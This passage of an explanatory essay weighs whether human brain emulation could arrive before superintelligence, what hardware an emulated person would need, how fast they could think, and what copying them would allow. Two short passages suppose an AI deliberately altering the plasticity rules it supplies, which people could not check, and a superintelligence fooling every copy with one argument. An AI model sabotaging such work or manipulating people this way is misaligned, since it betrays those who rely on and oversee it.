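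- Finding the rules for plasticity would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature and researchers would need at least two batches.
- Testing the process on a mouse would take 2 to 4 months, with more time for every failed attempt.
- Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

Each stage depends on the one before, so their times mostly add up. The total would be about six months if everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment. The author thinks it could easily take more than a year, and that "several years after AGI" is more plausible than several months. It would also be sensible to test the method on monkeys before using it on a person, which would take more time.

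The estimate assumes that a superintelligence would use refined versions of known laboratory methods. Scanning a living brain seems infeasible, because MRI is thousands of times too coarse and light scatters after about a millimetre of tissue. The author admits not looking hard for stranger possibilities, such as nanoscale machines, and doubts them mainly because any method would have to extract petabytes of information from a small, delicate object. The argument is good evidence about what a near-superintelligent AI could do soon after its creation, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do with years to design new instruments.

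Whether emulation could come between AGI and superintelligence therefore depends on how quickly AI goes from one to the other. There would probably be time if that took a decade, but almost none if it took a few months, even with unlimited money.

### Whether the research brings AI sooner

People who want emulation to arrive first might try to speed up the research. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) argues that this could backfire, because researchers are very unlikely to go straight to a full emulation, and AI developers could immediately use any partial emulation produced along the way.

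A partial emulation in this sense might be a rule by which the cortex learns from few examples, written as an algorithm. It need not look like a person, or even talk or learn by itself. Solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems could then leave the world with more powerful AI and no emulated people. On this argument, a programme that ran out of money or time when almost finished would be worse than no programme.

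Estimates of how much neuroscience has helped AI weaken the argument. One of the memo's appendices sorts the main advances in deep learning by how much neuroscience influenced them. It lists a strong influence only on the basic idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images, and none on the transformer design behind today's language models or the standard method of training networks. The appendix estimates that neuroscience supplies about 3 per cent of AI progress and that $100 million would be about 7 per cent of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2 per cent, so the money would bring AI forward by less than a day for each year that remained.

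This estimate averages over a history in which nobody had a complete mammalian connectome or a working model of one, so it could miss a single large discovery. The same appendix considers a 20 per cent chance per decade of an insight from the brain that advances AI by five years, which raises the estimated contribution to 10 per cent. The risk of speeding up AI is greatest if present AI methods stall because they lack something the brain does. Emulation would also have its best chance of arriving before superintelligence then, because AI developers would have been delayed. The people with the most reason to fund emulation as a way to get there first therefore also have the most reason to worry about partial emulations.

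In reply to the LessWrong version of the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes mostly agreed about emulation research in general, though he called this a weakly held guess. He made an exception for mapping whole brains, and said certain connectomics projects were among the things he was most enthusiastic about. The distinction makes sense because a connectome leaves out the rules for plasticity, which an AI developer would want most. A project to study plasticity across all types of human neuron would carry more of the risk, but emulating a person would require it.

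### The case for a crash programme

Emulation research is a tiny field, so more money might speed it up a great deal. Fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and djbinder puts its annual funding in the low tens of millions of dollars. djbinder accepts that spending on the scale of AI, hundreds of billions of dollars, would meaningfully change when emulation arrives. Schons estimates that about $100 million would pay for an industrial process for scanning and recording fish or insect brains, and he has sketched a single facility devoted to building a human emulation.

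The best-known proposal of this kind comes from David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, who presented it at a Foresight Institute workshop on emulation. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue about the plan, with participants including Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its organiser thought the plan "huge if true" but found that few people knew of it. The participants first discussed whether barcoding neurons would hold the plan back. E11 Bio has since developed protein barcodes, which partly resolves that concern, but nobody has used them to trace a whole mammalian brain.

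Barcodes help with wiring but do little for plasticity, which is now the less certain half of the problem. This is the main reason to doubt that a crash programme would save much time. djbinder also argues that a small field can't absorb a billion dollars quickly, because building laboratories and training staff takes years, and that AGI would soon repeat much of the work. A mouse connectome that lacked an important chemical marker might be worthless. By djbinder's estimates, $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months.

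Time saved matters most if governments halt AI development and the halt may not last. Suppose it has the same chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and earlier spending saves Δ months. The benefit is the chance that the halt lasts long enough for the faster programme but not for the slower one:

benefit = e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hΔe^(−hT).

For small Δ, the benefit is largest when the halt lasts T months on average, and it then equals Δ/(eT), where e is about 2.718. If T is 12 months and Δ is 0.3, the benefit is 0.9 per cent. The author thinks the real benefit would be lower, because the halt is unlikely to be exactly the best length, and gives only a 1 per cent chance that such a halt happens and emulated people prove useful.

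The result is very sensitive to Δ. If a crash programme could save six of the twelve months, the same formula, without the approximation, gives a benefit of up to 25 per cent. So the case for spending billions depends on whether researchers can learn the rules of plasticity without AGI's help. The author thinks they largely can't, but there has been so little serious work on this that there is little evidence either way.

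### Who would build the first machines for emulated people

The most likely order is AGI, then a period of rapid progress in AI, then emulated people. Emulation would come first only if AGI took until the middle of the century or later, or if governments halted AI long enough for emulation research to catch up. Since superintelligence might follow soon after AGI, it may well exist before the first emulated people do.

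Even if emulations arrived somewhat before superintelligence, advanced AI would have traced the neurons, chosen the experiments and written the model. One emulated person would also need a large share of a data centre, as the next section explains, and most companies that own data centres that large build or serve AI. A firm whose systems were almost superintelligent would have the machines, money and scientific ability to produce the first emulation. It would also have a reason to let those systems design later machines, because they would do it better than its engineers.

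The first emulated people might still run on ordinary chips designed by human engineers, particularly if emulation came within a year or two of AGI. A government might also build its own scanners and data centre, and use AI only for work that people could check. But people would find it hard to check the AI's work on plasticity rules, where the science is weakest. If the AI made a mistake in these rules or changed them on purpose, the emulated person might pass every early test and begin to think differently only after months of experience. Human scientists would have no independent set of rules to compare with the AI's unless they had done much of the work themselves before AGI arrived.

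In most plausible futures, a superintelligence or a company's near-superintelligent AI would build the first hardware made for emulated people, and probably write the software that runs on it.

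## What hardware would one emulated person need, and how fast could they think?

How much hardware an emulated person would need depends on how much of the brain's detail matters, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. A small rack of AI chips could manage the lowest figure, but all the world's computers together could not come near the highest. Zanichelli and colleagues take two kinds of model that neuroscientists already use and calculate how much hardware each would need at the scale of a human brain.

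### Counting the operations

Estimates of the number of synapses connecting a human brain's 86 billion neurons range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The calculation here uses 170 trillion, which is close to the most precise figure available, 164 trillion for the neocortex alone. A spike lasts only about a millisecond, so the computer simulates the brain in steps that each cover 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. One second of thought takes 10,000 steps.

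The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the kind Eon Systems used for its fly. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five connected compartments, follows the flow of ions through the membrane of each, and lets a synapse weaken or strengthen for up to a few seconds after use. The LessWrong memo that estimated scanning costs also gives the cost of running this detailed model, using the 2025 report's data files:

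synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 operations × 10,000 steps ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 per second

neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 345 operations × 10,000 steps ≈ 3 × 10^17 per second

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, 98 per cent of them for synapses. Even the detailed model cannot form lasting memories, and it omits neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond). Some researchers think a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

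Hardware on this scale is usually measured in H100s, chips that Nvidia designed for AI. One H100 does about 6.7 × 10^13 ordinary operations a second, so the detailed model would need about 209,000 of them to run in real time. The chip's advertised speed is more than ten times higher, but it comes from circuits that only multiply large, dense tables of numbers, which is most of what AI models do. An emulation couldn't use those circuits because a brain's connections are too sparse and irregular.

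Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a system like Colossus, an xAI cluster that had 100,000 H100s at the time, could run a human emulation, but they assume it reaches its advertised speed. On ordinary operations, Colossus could have run the detailed model at about half of real-time speed, or almost in real time with less precise numbers.

### Why memory is the tighter limit

The main difficulty is reading memory fast enough, because a chip has to fetch each synapse's data before it can compute with it. At 16 bytes per synapse and 10,000 steps a second, the model would read 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10^12, so the job would take nine million chips, over 40 times as many as the arithmetic alone would.

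Most of that reading is unnecessary. If a neuron fires once a second, its synapses receive no spike in 9,999 of every 10,000 steps. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one go how the synapse has changed since the last spike. That takes about 100 operations per spike instead of 80,000 per second.

The work on synapses falls about 800-fold, but the total falls much less. Ion flows change continuously, so the program still has to update the neurons at every step. Those updates were 2 per cent of the original work but make up nearly all of what remains. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven methods to cut the total by several orders of magnitude, but on the figures above, Amdahl's law limits the saving for the detailed human model to about 47-fold. The memo assumes a saving of between 10-fold and 50-fold, allowing for overheads.

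After this saving, the number of chips depends mainly on how much memory the emulation needs, because the program has to keep every synapse in memory even when it is idle. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. A synapse that can learn needs perhaps 32 bytes instead of 16, to record its recent activity and how permanent a change has become.

| Assumptions about the synapses | Memory (petabytes) | H100s needed to hold it |
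|---|---|---|
| No lasting learning | 2.7 | 34,000 |
| Lasting learning | 5.4 | 68,000 |
| Learning, with some numbers stored less precisely | 4.5 | 56,000 |
| Learning, with nearly all numbers stored less precisely | 3.5 | 44,000 |
| As above, after deleting some of the weakest synapses | 2 | 25,000 |
| As above, after deleting most of them | 1 | 12,500 |

The memo estimates that each emulated person would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 as the central figure. It also estimates that each would need 3 to 5 petabytes of memory, which would take 37,500 to 62,500 H100s. These estimates are consistent only if the low and central chip counts assume that developers delete a large share of the person's synapses. Synapses vary widely in strength, so many of the weakest may contribute little, but nobody has tested deleting them in a detailed brain model, and a faint memory might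 depend on them. For a faithful emulation, 40,000 to 70,000 H100s is a better estimate.

Working software gives some support to the higher figures. *Gaussian and exponential lateral connectivity on distributed spiking neural network simulation* (2018) reports that a synapse without learning took 26 to 34 bytes, compared with an expected 12. At that rate, a human brain would fill the memory of 55,000 to 72,000 H100s. The Fudan simulation ran on 14,012 chips with 16 gigabytes each, so it had less than 5 bytes of memory for each of its 47.8 trillion synapses. But it used the simple kind of neuron, and its synapses stored nothing about learning.

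El Capitan, an American supercomputer, already has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, almost exactly the table's figure for a person who can learn, before any savings. Machines like it typically cost about $600 million. Later chips hold more memory than the H100, and 12,000 to 19,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, with 288 gigabytes each, would be enough.

### How fast this hardware could run a person

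At a speedup of N, the computer has 100/N microseconds for each time step. The memo's central estimate spreads the brain over 20,000 chips, so each holds 4.3 million neurons. Updating them once takes

4.3 × 10^6 × 345 operations ÷ (1.3 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 11 microseconds,

where the figure for the chip is its top speed with less precise numbers. Even if nothing else took any time, the person could think at most about nine times faster than a human.

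The top speed depends on the number of chips. With the 44,000 chips that hold a complete set of synapses, each step would take about 5 microseconds and the top speed would be about 19 times real time. Deleting synapses to save money lowers the top speed, because it leaves fewer chips to update the same neurons. Modeling each neuron in more detail would lower it too. With a hundred compartments per neuron instead of five, the 20,000 chips could not reach even half of real time.

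The memo's author thinks a speedup of about five is achievable, but the memo's figures for memory traffic imply less. Each spike that reaches a synapse moves about 64 bytes in and out of memory. If the average neuron fires once a second, running the brain in real time takes 1.1 × 10^16 bytes a second. A set of 44,000 H100s can move at most 1.3 × 10^17. But the synapses that a spike reaches are scattered through memory, and the memo assumes that chips then reach only 10 to 30 per cent of their peak rate. The speedup would therefore be between 1.2 and 3.6. For the 20,000-chip version, which has fewer synapses, it would be between about 1 and 3.

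Those figures also depend on how active the brain is. Zanichelli and colleagues report averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second in human recordings, and 10 to 20 or more in some neurons during a task. At an average of three a second, the person would run three times slower and might not keep up with real time. On today's chips, an emulated person would probably think about as fast as an ordinary human, and at best a few times faster.

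### Whether all the chips have to wait for each other

The memo gives another limit, a speedup of about 100. It assumes that every chip must finish a step and exchange spikes with the others before any chip starts the next step. At that speedup, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a signal takes to cross a network and return, so adding chips would not raise the speedup further.

Simulators already have a way around this. A spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre and cross a synapse, so a neuron that fires now cannot affect a neuron on another chip until that delay has passed. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) explains that the computers exchange spikes only at intervals equal to the shortest delay in the network, and each calculates its own neurons in between. A companion paper with the same title (2021) used a delay of 1.5 milliseconds for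 all connections, so the computers exchanged spikes once every 15 steps.

If d is the interval between exchanges in microseconds of simulated time, and L is how long an exchange really takes, then waiting for the network limits the speedup to

N ≤ d / L.

With L at one microsecond, exchanging spikes at every step gives a limit of 100, and exchanging them every 1.5 milliseconds gives 1,500.

A real brain is harder to simulate than a model with equal delays, because its delays range from several milliseconds between distant regions to a fraction of a millisecond between neurons a few micrometres apart. Programmers can put most close neighbours on the same chip. Some will still be split between chips, but each chip needs to exchange spikes often only with the few that hold adjoining tissue, and engineers can install those side by side. Neurons with direct electrical links have almost no delay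 and would have to share a chip.

*CerebroSim* (2026) applies the same idea at a scale of 100 trillion synapses, on a supercomputer called LineShine. Its software sends urgent spikes at full speed and sends the others during their delay, while the processors keep calculating. It also bundles messages going the same way, because many tiny packets slow a network down. The result is exactly the same as if every spike had travelled separately. The model's wiring, like Fudan's, comes from MRI scans, so the simulation tests only the computing.

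Communication still limits speed, but a limit of 100 times real time is too low by about a factor of ten. In *Real-time cortical simulations* (2018), most of the communication time came from the delay in starting each message, rather than the amount of data, for the network sizes tested. The 2018 work on memory per synapse found that giving neurons longer-range connections within an area of cortex made each synaptic event take 1.9 to 2.3 times as much processing time. Memory traffic is a more serious obstacle than communication, because it would limit H100s to a few times real time.

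### What researchers have run

Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, simulated small networks that could learn. They wanted speed because the learning rules depend on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes, while the effects build up over hours or days. On ordinary computers, they could simulate several thousand neurons in real time, but getting much beyond ten times real time was difficult. This was partly because of the delay in passing messages between processors, which adding more processors does not reduce. They concluded that going substantially faster would take special hardware.

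Since then, network size has increased more than speed. According to *Efficient parameter calibration and real-time simulation of large-scale spiking neural networks*, a single machine can run 100,000 simple neurons in real time. IBM's experimental INC-3000 computer ran a standard model of a square millimetre of cortex, with about 80,000 neurons, roughly four times faster than real time. Both networks have about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain.

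Human-scale simulations run much more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons that ran 578 times slower than real time on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer. The Fudan simulation was faster. Its best-known speed, about 120 times slower than real time, seems to apply when its neurons fired 30 times a second on average. When they fired seven times a second, it ran 65 times slower than real time, according to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022).

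*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), by the Fudan researchers, attributes the slowness to limited memory size and limited memory and communication bandwidth. Arithmetic was not the limit, since a few hundred H100s could have done all the calculation in real time, assuming 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. The paper also reports that no technology then available could run a realistic model of nearly a whole human brain faster than real time.

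Their results also give a way to check the estimates for an emulated person. Each Fudan chip handled between about 370 and 860 million synaptic events a second, calculated by multiplying synapses by firing rate and dividing by the running time. Running a person in real time on 40,000 chips, with neurons firing once a second, would require each chip to handle about 4.3 billion, or 5 to 12 times as many. An H100 is newer and faster, so a well-written program might achieve that, but the detailed neurons and the learning would make it harder. Real time looks like a reasonable target for present technology, though nobody has come close to it.

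Neuromorphic chips, which are designed to work more like neurons, avoid some of the memory problem by storing connections next to the circuits that use them. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention is Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Emulating a human brain would take about 75 of these systems to hold its neurons but over 1,300 to hold its synapses.

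BrainScaleS, a neuromorphic machine built at Heidelberg, has analogue circuits that behave like neurons instead of calculating their equations. They run roughly 10,000 times faster than living cells, but users cannot set how long signals take to travel. *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (2014) tested how much this matters by giving every connection in a model network the same 1.5-millisecond delay. The network behaved much as it had with realistic delays, but longer delays slowed its rhythm and made it less able to sustain activity. An emulated person would be a harder test than a generic network, because small distortions could change how the person thinks. BrainScaleS is also far too small to emulate a person.

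### What a speedup of a thousand or a million would need

Writers who expect emulated people to match machines usually assume much higher speeds. Hanson takes a speedup of 1,000 as typical and thinks the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an emulation running a million times faster than a brain and doing a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. At that speed, eight hours would be equivalent to about 913 years.

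The hardware needed could plausibly grow in proportion to speed over part of the range. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, makes the same assumption, up to a limit set by how far the hardware can split a brain into parallel parts. At a speedup of 1,000, memory traffic would reach 1.1 × 10^19 bytes a second. If H100s again achieved 10 to 30 per cent of their peak, one person would need 12 to 36 million of them. The memo cites a forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2026. At 700 watts each, the chips for one person would use 8 to 25 gigawatts, as much as 8 to 25 large nuclear reactors produce.

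By the same calculation, an emulation running at a million times human speed would use more electricity than the world generates. Its computer would also have to be small. Signals between distant brain regions take several milliseconds. At that speedup, a five-millisecond delay would shrink to five nanoseconds, during which light in an optical fibre travels about a metre, so the whole computer could be only about a metre wide. At a speedup of 1,000, it could be about a kilometre across, the size of a large data centre.

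None of this conflicts with physical law. Sandberg notes that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, an event-driven emulation doing 3.2 × 10^17 operations a second in real time would need only about a watt. H100s use millions of times more power for the same work. Hanson's ems rely on hardware that gets closer to this limit because it is specialised for emulation and partly reversible, so it erases fewer bits. An emulated person running at 1,000 times human speed would need similar hardware, with petabytes of memory next to the processors.

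Zanichelli and colleagues report that processing speed has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement would take about 13 years for processing, 29 years for memory and 41 years for links. Hardware could improve faster than this with new designs, particularly if advanced AI creates them.

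Simpler neuron models could also speed up the emulation. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, against about 3,450 for the detailed model. But simpler neurons would not help much while memory traffic sets the limit, since every spike still has to reach its synapses. A bigger speedup would come from replacing the brain model with a compact neural network trained to behave the same way. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that matching the brain's cognitive work takes about 10^15 operations a second. If someone could compress a person to that, 20,000 H100s might run them over 1,000 times faster than real time.

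The result might be only a simulation of the person, though. Compressing the next few seconds of someone's responses seems much easier than compressing how their beliefs and memories would change over years. Trainers would also need examples of that long-term change, which they could get only by running the slower, full emulation for a long time.

The hardware available to the first emulated people will depend on which part of the technology arrives last. Computing power arrives last in 56 per cent of Sandberg's simulated futures, and the first emulation then has little or no hardware to spare. Neuroscience arrives last in 35 per cent, and computers may by then be good enough to run people very fast. Sandberg warned that the model mostly reflects his own guesses. The rules of plasticity now look like the hardest part, so neuroscience may well come last, and the first emulated people may have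 better hardware than today's. But if they arrive within a few years of AGI, in the 2030s, chips will have had little time to improve unless AI redesigns them.

### What speed cannot hurry

Thinking faster would not speed up the rest of the world. An emulated biologist thinking 1,000 times faster than a biological human would experience 83 to 250 years while waiting one to three months for a batch of lab-grown neurons to mature. They could avoid the boredom by pausing or slowing down.

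Amdahl's law applies to projects as well as to computer programs. If a research team spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments, then thinking 1,000 times faster finishes the work in just over half the time. Proving theorems and writing software involve little waiting, so an emulated person could get nearly the full benefit there. Developing a drug or building a chip factory depends much more on physical steps. Hanson expects an economy of emulated people to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce other goods. He does not expect faster thinking by itself to add much to growth.

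Smaller machines could shorten some physical delays because they can move and turn more quickly. Hanson calculates that a robot body natural for an em at 1,000 times human speed would be about a millimetre tall. Swarms of such bodies could do delicate assembly quickly, but they could not make cells grow or concrete set faster.

Fast ems would also find it harder to talk to each other over long distances. Hanson calculates that ems at 1,000 times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. Light takes about 0.1 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second, about a normal reaction time. At a million times human speed, the limit falls to 15 metres. A message from London to New York and back takes about 56 milliseconds by optical fibre, so two ems in those cities running at 1,000 times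 human speed would wait nearly a minute for each reply.

Biological humans would seem slower still. To someone thinking at 1,000 times human speed, a person who took ten seconds to answer a question would seem to take almost three hours, and an hour's meeting would seem to last about 42 days. Emulated people could prepare thoroughly for such a meeting. But when they needed approval from a parliament, a court or voters, getting it would take as long as it does now.

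A superintelligence would face the same delays, since it can't make cells grow faster either, but it might need fewer experiments if it could learn more from each one.

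## What would copying emulated people add?

Even if nobody could run an emulated person much faster than a biological one, more hardware could still run more of them. Each copy would have its own machine, so the number of copies would depend on the supply of chips, not on the slow memory and network links that limit speed. At about 40,000 H100s per person, the whole supply forecast for the end of 2026 could run about a thousand people if it were used for nothing else. Hanson assumes far cheaper hardware, and the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* describes a population of many billions and perhaps trillions.

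### What copies could do that separate people cannot

A copy starts with everything the original knows, so training one person is enough for a whole group of copies. If an expert takes 25 years to raise and train, that averages about nine days for each of 1,000 copies. Firms could also take more risks with training. Hanson expects them to want trainees who turn out very differently, because they can copy the best one, and to want consistent performance from workers. Firms could also copy a whole team that already works well together.

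Some copies would work on a single task for a few hours and then end. Hanson calls them "spurs" and estimates that they cut the cost of work by a factor of two or three, though what they learn from it is lost. Sleep and leisure probably explain most of the saving. Someone who works eight hours a day needs three hours of hardware time for each hour of work, while a spur starts rested and ends when tired. Hanson expects ems to see ending a spur as choosing not to remember something.

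Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, goes further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He proposes that operators save an emulated person's state often, find the moment when the person works best, and start a fresh copy from that moment for every short task. He thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer job, the person would first study the problem, and the operators would then save a new version to copy.

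Saved versions could also be used to check for and undo changes in a person. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save themselves every five minutes of experience. If someone became depressed, colleagues could restore an earlier version, and if someone's values seemed to be changing, they could ask an earlier version about it. Consulting earlier versions might reveal the slow faults in plasticity that a short test would miss. But at 5.4 petabytes per person, saving full copies that often would fill about 1,600 petabytes per day of experience, so operators would probably store only the changes.

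Copies also remember the same life up to the moment of copying, so each knows how the others think. Hanson expects ems to trust their copies more than people now trust relatives or identical twins. Temporary copies might also create trust between strangers. If Ann has secret evidence that would change Ben's mind, each could put a copy into a sealed computer, where Ann's copy shows the evidence to Ben's copy. The computer then releases a single yes or no and erases both copies. Ben learns whether the evidence would convince him, but not what it is. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest a similar method, in which an inspector searches a private computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards the memory. These methods could help people check a rival's claims, but only if everyone trusts the computer that runs them.

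### Shulman's superorganisms

Most of these savings depend on ending copies, and a copy who wanted to keep living would resist. Shulman argues that competition would therefore favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

He thinks some people's existing views would make them willing to be replaced by copies. Some philosophers believe that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so replacing a person with a copy made the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening out. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so millions of times if other copies could take up her life. Even someone who cared only about her own future copies would want them to care about one another, and could train them to.

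Competition for hardware would favour superorganisms. Once copying had driven wages down to the cost of the hardware, a group that was even modestly more productive could outbid everyone else for computers, and people who insisted on surviving could no longer afford to run. A government could ban superorganisms, but if economies double every few weeks, a country that allowed them could soon overtake it. That country might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but kills 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. Ordinary people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies as it built new hardware.

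Shulman worries that a ruler could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with copies of one loyal person, replacing each copy after a short time so that its loyalty didn't change. There might be as many of these copies as there are other residents. He warns that this could produce a permanent totalitarianism, though the same staff could equally enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

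Copying emulated people could let groups that distrust each other enforce agreements. Two governments might send joint teams of copies to inspect both countries. The teams would run inside a program whose code everyone could read, and would send only short, public messages. Operators would regularly return them to a saved state so that they could not carry military secrets home, and any member could raise the alarm independently. Extending this to more countries could produce a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single authority at the highest level, able to keep competition under control. Shulman fears that without one, emulated people would have to accept risky changes to their minds to keep up, until their descendants no longer valued anything that earlier people cared about. He recommends choosing and testing the first emulated people carefully.

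The danger would exist even without competition that selects for loyal copies, because an organisation with enough hardware could deliberately create a loyal police force by copying one willing person.

### Hanson's reply and his copy clans

Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that coordination can bring huge gains but doubts that shared values are an easy way to get it. Among animals and in human organisations, loyalty is strong in small groups and weaker in large ones. People who share values exactly can still coordinate badly. He also does not think values sit in a small, separate part of the mind that could stay fixed while everything else adapts. Copies who did different work would probably come to want different things, and finding and correcting the differences might take a lot of effort.

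He also thinks contracts and property rights would bring most of the same gains. An em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. Ems would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from stealing from them or enslaving them, and applying those rights among copies of the same person would take little extra effort. He suspects that making people still more loyal would have drawbacks, perhaps less mental agility, because evolution and culture have already done much to make humans loyal. He concludes that groups of ems might be somewhat larger than today's organisations, but he sees nothing to suggest they would grow to cover a whole civilisation.

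Shulman's answer to drifting values is to keep returning every copy to the same saved state. Hanson objects that this would greatly reduce innovation, since the copies could not accumulate what they learn. The objection is strong for researchers and managers but much weaker for the guards, inspectors and clerks whom Shulman's totalitarian ruler would need, because their work changes little from day to day.

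In Hanson's book, the main unit is the clan, made up of all the copies of one original human. Its members have their own jobs and wages, but the clan is legally liable for them and regulates their behaviour to protect its reputation. It also advises them based on the experience of millions of similar copies. Hanson expects clans to discourage arguments and competition among their members, and he expects firms to build teams of people who think in different ways.

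Hanson also expects clans to cause political problems. Clan favouritism would be a worse problem than family favouritism is now, and could make expert advice less reliable. Shifting coalitions of clans might dominate firms and cities. Strong central rulers would also become more feasible, partly because they could put temporary copies of themselves in positions of trust. Hanson rejects the superorganism but still expects copying to concentrate power.

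### What a thousand copies could get done

Amdahl's law limits a group of copies in the same way that it limits a group of processors. If copies can divide 95 per cent of a task among themselves and one person must do the rest, 1,000 copies finish it

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/1,000) ≈ 19.6

times as fast as one person would. The table gives the result for other tasks and numbers of copies.

| Share of the task that copies can divide | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
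|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

For the task that is 95 per cent divisible, the last 900 copies add very little speed. They need not waste much hardware, since operators can pause them while one person does the indivisible part. The best way to finish sooner is to run that person faster. If that person thought three times as fast as the others, the 1,000 copies would finish about 57 times as fast as one person working alone at the others' speed.

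Copies add even less to judgement. Suppose n people each estimate something and the group takes the average. Let σ² be the variance of one person's error and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors, so that ρ is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The variance of the average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For m people whose mistakes are unrelated, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges to which the group is equivalent:

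m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 copies and ρ at 0.5, m is just under 2, and adding copies cannot raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2. Nobody knows what ρ would be for copies of one person. If it were 0.9, the 1,000 copies would count as about 1.1 independent judges.

Copying several different people works much better than copying one. If the errors of two copies of the same person had a correlation of 0.5, and those of two different people only 0.1, ten people without copies would count as about five independent judges. Copying each of them 100 times would raise this to about seven, while 1,000 different people would count as about ten. Ten well-chosen people would therefore provide most of the judgement, and copying them would mainly add labour.

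Looking for mistakes differs from averaging opinions because a copy who finds a flaw in a proof can show it to the others. If finding the flaw depends only on luck, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 1,000 copies will almost certainly find it. But if only one person in a hundred thinks in the way needed to see it, 1,000 copies of one person have only a 1 per cent chance, whereas 1,000 different people would almost certainly succeed. A superintelligence that found an argument to fool one copy could use it on all of them. Giving copies different educations could reduce these shared blind spots, but they would then have less of the common background that makes them trust one another.

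There is no direct evidence about groups of copies. Joseph Henrich argues that a society's inventiveness depends largely on how freely information spreads among its members. *What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, draws on Henrich's work and adds that population size seems to be the main influence on how fast a society produces ideas. But historical populations consisted of different people with different experiences, so their record is better evidence about the effect of adding people than of adding copies.

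The evidence on coordination is a little more favourable. Large groups suffer from free-riding, because each member's effort makes almost no difference to the result. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) discusses this problem as a reason for merging minds, but copies who cared about the same outcome should suffer less from it even without merging. Hanson notes that human communities have grown from bands of 20 to 50 people to cities of up to 10 million, which suggests that better institutions can make very large groups work without shared values.

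### Why copies could not easily pool what they learn

AI developers already combine the learning of many copies of a neural network. During training, identical copies process different data, and the training program averages the resulting corrections and applies them to every copy. Patel imagines an automated company taking this much further, with a central AI that sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn through summaries, direct exchange of internal representations, or edits to its own connections. He is 25 per cent sure that firms of advanced AIs will work roughly like this, and says he is not describing emulations.

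Averaging works in training because the copies stay identical from one step to the next. Two emulated copies would start to differ as soon as they had different experiences. They would strengthen different synapses and, over weeks, grow different new ones. A brain also stores many memories in overlapping sets of synapses, so adding one copy's changes to the other's might damage both sets of memories. Hanson also says in his reply to Shulman that there may be "no easy way to merge" copies who have adapted to different tasks.

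Sotala and Valpola say that earlier writers mostly assumed emulated people would have no special way to share new memories. They propose linking brains through an "exocortex", an artificial extension that becomes part of a person's mind, and combining the synaptic changes there. They leave many practical details to experiment. They estimate that joining two biological brains would take at least millions of connections, compared with the 200–250 million nerve fibres between the brain's two halves. Software could easily make that many connections between emulated people. Working out how to combine the synaptic changes would be much harder, though it might be feasible for copies who had been apart for only an hour.

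Hanson suggests that copies of an emulated person could read each other's surface thoughts by putting matching brain areas into matching states. This would work best soon after copying, and it would not transfer what one copy had learned in a year of study.

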